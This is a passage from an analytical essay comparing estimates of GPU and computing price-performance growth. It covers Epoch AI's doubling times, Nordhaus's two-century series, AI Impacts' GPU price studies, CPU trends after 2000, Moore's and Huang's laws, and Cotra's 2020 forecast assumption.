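The second row uses Epoch's own endpoints. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a factor of 2.5 in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because performance per dollar rose fastest in the middle of the period, and a jump there adds one and a half times as much to a least-squares slope as to the slope between the endpoints. Performance per dollar was also unusually high in the first quarter, when nearly a third of spending went to a group of chips that included Google's. Starting one quarter later raises the growth rate between endpoints to 48% a year, so the 40% is only weak evidence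 against the 49%.

Epoch AI's prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are a more obvious problem, because they aren't comparable with its prices for Nvidia's. Neither company sold its chips directly during the period, so Epoch AI used what each paid its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's own large margin. You et al. estimate that Google pays about $4,100 for its TPU v6e, which costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make. Nvidia's B200 costs perhaps $6,000 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, the TPU offers about 3.6 times as much FP16 speed per dollar as the B200. With both priced at manufacturing cost, it offers about 1.4 times as much. An outside customer could not have bought a TPU at Google's price.

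But this raises the level of the trend more than its slope. The third row of the table includes only Nvidia's five main product lines, and growth is still 48% a year.

The number format makes a bigger difference. On nearly all of these chips, halving the bits doubles the speed, so the choice between FP8 and FP4 does not affect TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, is an exception. It runs about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its TPP is about one and a half times as high in FP4.

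Epoch does not state which number format it used for the GB300, but it must have used FP4. It says the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. The GB300's TPP would be about 130 times the P100's in FP8 or FP16, and between 180 and 200 times in FP4.

That follows the definition of TPP, which takes the best format a chip offers. It is reasonable for buyers who can run their models in FP4, but developers who need 8 bits or more get none of the gain. You and colleagues count only formats of 8 bits or more in the sales data behind the estimate. Scoring the GB300 that way lowers growth to 40% a year. Like tensor cores, the FP4 boost is a one-time jump, and it comes at the end of a short series.

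The price of the H100 matters about as much. Epoch assumes it fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which raises the same chip's price-performance each year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Using $25,000 in every year, with total spending unchanged, gives growth of 42%. That price is probably too low for 2023, when buyers faced a shortage, and You and colleagues' revenue estimates imply an average nearer $30,000. Combined with FP8 scoring, though, a constant $25,000 gives a doubling time of 2.4 years, close to Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate.

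### Memory and communication

All these rates use peak arithmetic speed, but memory per dollar has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, memory capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar 8%. Progress was nevertheless faster on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which counts memory and communication, than in computing capacity alone. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and 8-bit computing capacity 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. The comparison covers capacity and not cost, so it does not give a doubling time per dollar.

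## Comparison with earlier estimates and the long-run cost of computing

In their 2022 study for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared their doubling time for GPU price-performance, 2.46 years, with earlier estimates by economists and computer scientists, which range from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Over the 15 years their dataset covers, price-performance would grow about 69-fold with a doubling time of 2.46 years, 660-fold with 1.6 years and only 11-fold with 4.4 years. Much of the range arises because researchers measured different things over different years.

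### Computing costs since the nineteenth century

The Yale economist William Nordhaus assembled the longest series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covering 253 devices from pencil and paper through mechanical calculators to the PCs of 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

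No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so Nordhaus linked several. For the oldest machines he used the time to add two numbers, and for recent ones the time to run a set of real programs. One of the measures in between is a formula by the computer scientist Hans Moravec:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

Moravec's formula divides roughly the information a machine handles in one operation by the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Errors could build up when tests are linked like this, so Nordhaus had a Dell PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications as a check. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the linked series, which is very close over such a range.

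The cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion from 1850 to 2006, halving every 3.7 years on average, but nearly all of the fall came after 1944. The pace still varied after that. Computing power per dollar doubled every 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, slower than Epoch's GPU trend, and every 0.9 years in the following decade.

The 1.6-year doubling time in Epoch's table therefore can't cover the period since the nineteenth century. It matches an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*, where Nordhaus (2001) put growth at 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling every 1.6 years. Nordhaus (2017) extended the estimates to 2014 in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and wrote that costs fell 53% a year from 1940. That would be a total fall of 24 orders of magnitude, but the vertical axis of the accompanying chart spans only 16. The figure makes sense as 53% annual growth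 in computation per dollar, which is also a doubling every 1.6 years.

### MIPS, FLOP/s and shared data

Epoch's table lists Nordhaus's measure as MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic order to a processor, such as to add two numbers or move one within memory. A computer that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds runs at 5 MIPS. Nordhaus points out that plain MIPS doesn't account for how long the numbers are or how much work each instruction does, so he adjusted for both.

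The table below also includes two series that the research group AI Impacts reviewed in 2015. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published one in a 2008 report on simulating brains, and Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber published the other in 2014.

| Series | Measure per dollar | Period | Doubling time | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001 draft) | MIPS or equivalent | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years | 660-fold |
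| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 1.6 years | 660-fold |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 1940s to about 2002 | 1.7 years | 450-fold |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 1940s to about 2002 | 2.3 years | 90-fold |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | FLOP/s in FP32 | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 69-fold |

The agreement at 1.6 years is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Nordhaus's estimate and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both relied heavily on data Moravec had collected. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate dataset of computer prices, so their estimate of 1.7 years is a better check on that figure.

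Epoch's table also includes an estimate from AI Impacts that the price-performance of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or doubled every 2.32 years. This appears to be Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s result again. AI Impacts had compared that result with a list on Wikipedia that implied a tenfold gain every four years, and preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's because the list had only two entries from before 1990.

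Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates depend on the unit. In the same dataset, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). Epoch measured FLOP/s, so the fairer comparison is with the second rate, which is equivalent to doubling every 2.3 years and is close to Epoch's doubling time of 2.46 years.

### What happened to CPUs after 2000

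Most of the data in these series predate Epoch's GPUs. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to CPUs sold up to 2022, which allows a comparison over the same years. They took speeds from standard test programs, adjusted prices to 2021 dollars, and let the trend change slope in 2005 and 2015.

Averaged over four tests, CPU performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and about every 21 years from 2015 to 2022. (Coyle and Hampton print their slopes as percentages, but the slopes are in orders of magnitude, so their 1.4% a year since 2015 is about 3%.) The 2015 to 2022 average includes one test on which costs rose. On the two tests that measure how much work all of a CPU's cores can do together, which is closer to how a GPU works, the doubling time since 2015 was six to seven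 years.

One cause was the end of Dennard scaling around 2004. Until then, manufacturers could fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power use. After that, heat limited how fast each core could run, and chips gained speed mainly from more cores.

GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, more slowly than the 1.6 years Nordhaus estimated for computers in the late twentieth century. But GPUs improved faster than CPUs did over the same period, so their progress looks better than the comparison with Nordhaus's estimate suggests.

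Improvement in GPU price-performance seems to have slowed too. Coyle and Hampton used Epoch's unpublished data on the 470 GPUs to fit a trend line whose slope could change in 2015. Price-performance doubled every 2.1 years before 2015 (95% interval 1.9 to 2.4) and every 3.7 years afterward (2.7 to 6.0), a statistically significant difference. The fit doesn't show when the slowdown began, because they chose 2015 to match their CPU analysis and didn't search for the best-fitting year. Some of the slowdown may come from chips giving space to tensor cores from 2017, because FP32 speeds don't include tensor cores.

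Long-run series also include gains from switching to a different kind of machine. Nordhaus's series covers mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, while Epoch's covers only GPUs. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index to see how much the switch from CPUs to GPUs mattered. After 2015, performance per dollar in their index doubled about every 16 years if GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the data, and about every 3.6 years if they made up half.

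### AI Impacts and the cheapest GPUs

Before 2022, the most detailed study of GPU prices was AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by Asya Bergal. It tracks the lowest available price per FLOP/s instead of averaging over all GPUs. Bergal first used release prices, adjusted for inflation, and recorded the minimum every ten days. The lowest FP32 price per FLOP/s in the data dated from 2017, and nobody claimed a $20 reward for finding a lower one.

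Bergal then repeated the analysis with market prices from Passmark, a benchmarking site whose prices seem to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. The data contain 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. One very low price is a poor guide to what buyers usually pay, so Bergal discarded the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period and used the lowest remaining price.

The table shows how many years it takes for the cost of computing speed to fall tenfold. A fused multiply-add, the operation tensor cores perform, multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step.

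| Format | Release prices | Market prices | AI Impacts' conclusion | Epoch's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 | 17 | 14.7 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| FP16 fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.1 |

Epoch's figures for two of the three formats differ from AI Impacts' conclusions, and Epoch does not explain why. Averaging the release-price and market-price results would give about 14.7 years for FP32, which matches Epoch's figure, but would not give its 6.1 years for fused multiply-adds. Epoch dates the study to 2019, so Epoch may have used an earlier version. If prices fall tenfold every 17 years, FP32 price-performance doubles every 5.1 years, rather than the 4.4 years implied by Epoch's figure, and grows less than eightfold in 15 years.

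Tensor cores can account for the fast trend in the bottom row. AI Impacts found that some GPUs with tensor cores were better value by about half an order of magnitude. A jump of that size in the middle of a five-year series adds about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year to the fitted slope. At market prices, the two FP16 rows differ by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI also objected that the bottom row's trend relied on only nine data points.

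### Where the gap with Epoch comes from

In FP32, Epoch's trend for all GPUs is 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, about twice AI Impacts' 0.059. Choosing the best GPUs accounts for roughly a third of the gap, since Epoch's trend for the best GPU of each month is 0.102. AI Impacts' trend in release prices is 0.080, and its remaining difference from 0.102 could come from the choice of GPUs, the dates, or how each study defines "best". Epoch counts the best GPU released each month even if an older one was better value, whereas AI Impacts' lowest release price stays flat until a new GPU beats it. Inflation can't explain the difference, because AI Impacts' adjustment for it would narrow the gap.

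Using market prices instead of release prices lowers the trend from 0.080 to 0.059. Part of the drop arises because the market data start only in 2011. Release prices from 2011 onwards give a tenfold fall in 13.5 years instead of 12.5. The rest may come from discounts on older cards. In March 2011 the Radeon HD 5850 was the best value on the market at about $185, compared with its release price of $259. At the start of 2011, the best value at market prices was about a quarter cheaper than the best value at release prices. If that discount had disappeared by 2020, it would explain almost all of the remaining difference.

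AI Impacts attributes a rise in market prices in 2017 to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying GPUs in large numbers, but the rise had little effect on the long-term trend. Stopping the FP32 data at the end of 2016 gives a tenfold fall in 16 years instead of 17.

AI Impacts prefers market prices because they are closer to what people pay. This reasoning suits someone buying a few cards, but applies less to an AI company ordering thousands of chips directly. Passmark also gives no quantities with its prices, so a very low price may have applied to only a handful of cards.

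### Whether Epoch's rate was faster than earlier GPU estimates

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu described their rate as "considerably faster than was generally found in prior work" on GPU price-performance. This is true of AI Impacts' FP32 results, including a 2017 estimate that FP32 price-performance grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts also estimated in 2017 that performance per dollar on Passmark's speed test doubled every 3.7 years.

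The evidence of a difference is weaker for FP16. AI Impacts' doubling time is 3.0 years and Epoch's is 2.30, but Epoch's interval extends to 3.62 years, so the two could be the same. AI Impacts' fused multiply-add trend is faster than Epoch's.

The Median Group's 2018 estimate, a doubling every 1.5 years in FP32, is faster still. At that rate, price-performance would grow about a thousandfold in 15 years. Epoch AI reported finding problems in the Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected, but did not say what the problems were or whether 1.5 years was the corrected figure. That makes it hard to give the estimate much weight. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also used the Median Group's data, so the disagreement is partly about how to analyse the same GPUs.

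Epoch's claim therefore depends mainly on one organisation's work in one number format. Its result for raw speed was not unusual. Su and colleagues had found in 2017 that GPU speed doubled every 2.4 years, compared with 2.31 years in Epoch's data.

### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law is about how many transistors fit in a given area of a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed in 1965 that the number doubled every year and in 1975 revised this to every two years, according to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Its relation to price-performance is

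FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors per mm²) × (mm² of chip per dollar) × (FLOP/s per transistor)

Moore's law covers only the first term, density. If density had doubled every two years while price-performance doubled every 2.46, the product of the other two terms would have fallen by about 6% a year. Those two terms can also improve. Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001, whereas CPU speeds in Coyle and Hampton's data have lagged behind it since 2000.

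Huang's law is Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling every 1.08 years. A later version, a thousandfold improvement in eight years, would mean a doubling every 0.8 years. Both refer to speed and leave out price. Even if the first version were exactly right, price-performance would double only about every 1.4 years, because the prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 14.8% a year.

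The speeds are not comparable either. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Huang's law covers a small set of recent Nvidia designs and moves from FP16 on the older chips to FP4 on the newer ones. As a result, it gives nearly double the progress they find. According to TPP figures, the GB300 of 2025 does 700 to 800 times as many operations a second in FP4 as the P100 of 2016 does in FP16, but only about 130 times as many when both use FP16.

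### Cotra's assumption

Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that price-performance would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.46 years, which it described as very well in line with this. GPUs had sustained about that rate, on average, over 15 years, so the assumption was not extravagant.

But Cotra was predicting a future rate, while Epoch had measured past progress, and their estimates of the past disagree. Cotra believed that price-performance had doubled every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018, and expected progress to speed up. That past rate is closer to AI Impacts' release-price trend, and to the 3.7 years that Coyle and Hampton found in Epoch's data after 2015. Someone who accepted the slower recent rate would still have needed a reason to expect a doubling time of 2.5 years. Over a decade, doubling every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold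 gain, while doubling every 3.5 years gives about a sevenfold one.

Epoch's 2026 estimate of 1.7 years covers the right period for checking Cotra's forecast. It suggests that Cotra was right to expect faster progress and may have underestimated the speedup. But the estimate measures speed in TPP rather than FP32, so the two Epoch figures alone do not show how much GPU progress accelerated.
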